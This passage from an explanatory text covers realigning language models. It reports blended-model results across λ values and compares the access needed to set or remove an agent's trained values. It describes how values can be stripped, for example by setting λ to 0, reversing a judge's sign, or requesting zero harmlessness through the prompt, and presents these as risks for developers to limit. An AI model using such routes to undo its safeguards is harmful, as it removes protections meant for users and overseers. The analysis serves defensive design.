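Running both models roughly doubles the time and memory needed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, reduce this by putting both versions in one model. They copy its bottom layer, train only the copy on preferences labelled by another AI model, and run the text through the model with and without it. These are their results for a model with seven billion parameters:

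| λ | Answers preferred by a judge (%) | Quality of second reply in a conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 5.58 |

Stronger alignment improved single answers up to a point but made follow-up replies worse, probably because the training examples contained only one reply each. The preferences covered helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, so the scores don't measure ethics alone.

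Once designers have found a good value of λ, they can train a model to imitate the blend, which makes the setting permanent and removes the extra computation at run time. Zhu and colleagues did this with a mathematics model in 200 training steps. With λ at 2, its answers became more accurate than the original model's and 42 per cent shorter.

### Who can change the agent's values?

Mujtaba and colleagues see being able to reverse training as an advantage, because a developer may have trained the wrong values into an agent or want to use the agent where those values don't apply. For example, an agent trained never to deceive would be a poor opponent in a game of bluffing. But a user with the same access can also remove the right values. A classifier that detects killing can steer an agent toward it just as well as away from it.

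Reversed steering is also a rather crude way to correct mistakes. A developer who regrets a ban on deception usually wants an agent that is willing to deceive when the task requires it, not one that prefers to deceive. If the original base policy is still available, going back to it is simpler and keeps more of the reward.

| Method | Access needed to set the values | Access needed to remove them |
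|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | The training process | The agent's parameters, or its action probabilities and control over its choices |
| Mixture with a judge | The agent's action probabilities, a judge and control over its choices | The steering strength or the judge's sign |
| Preference-conditioned policy | The training process, then the preference input | The preference input |
| Blended models | The outputs of both models | The value of λ |

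Training is harder to undo only if users can't access the agent's internal outputs. If a company runs the agent on its own computers and shows users only the final action, they can't mix in another policy, and the company can also keep them from tampering with a test-time judge. If users download the agent, they can mix in another policy or tamper with the judge.

If users can adjust a model's preferences, the developer needs to limit the settings they can choose. When the preference is part of the prompt, anyone who can write the whole prompt can ask for a model that is 100 per cent helpful and 0 per cent harmless. The developer can fix the weight on harmlessness in a part of the prompt that users can't edit or, for a blended model, restrict λ to a safe range. Neither limit works if people can download the model. A blended model with an adjustable λ always includes the unaligned version,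 so anyone who downloads it can get that version by setting λ to 0.
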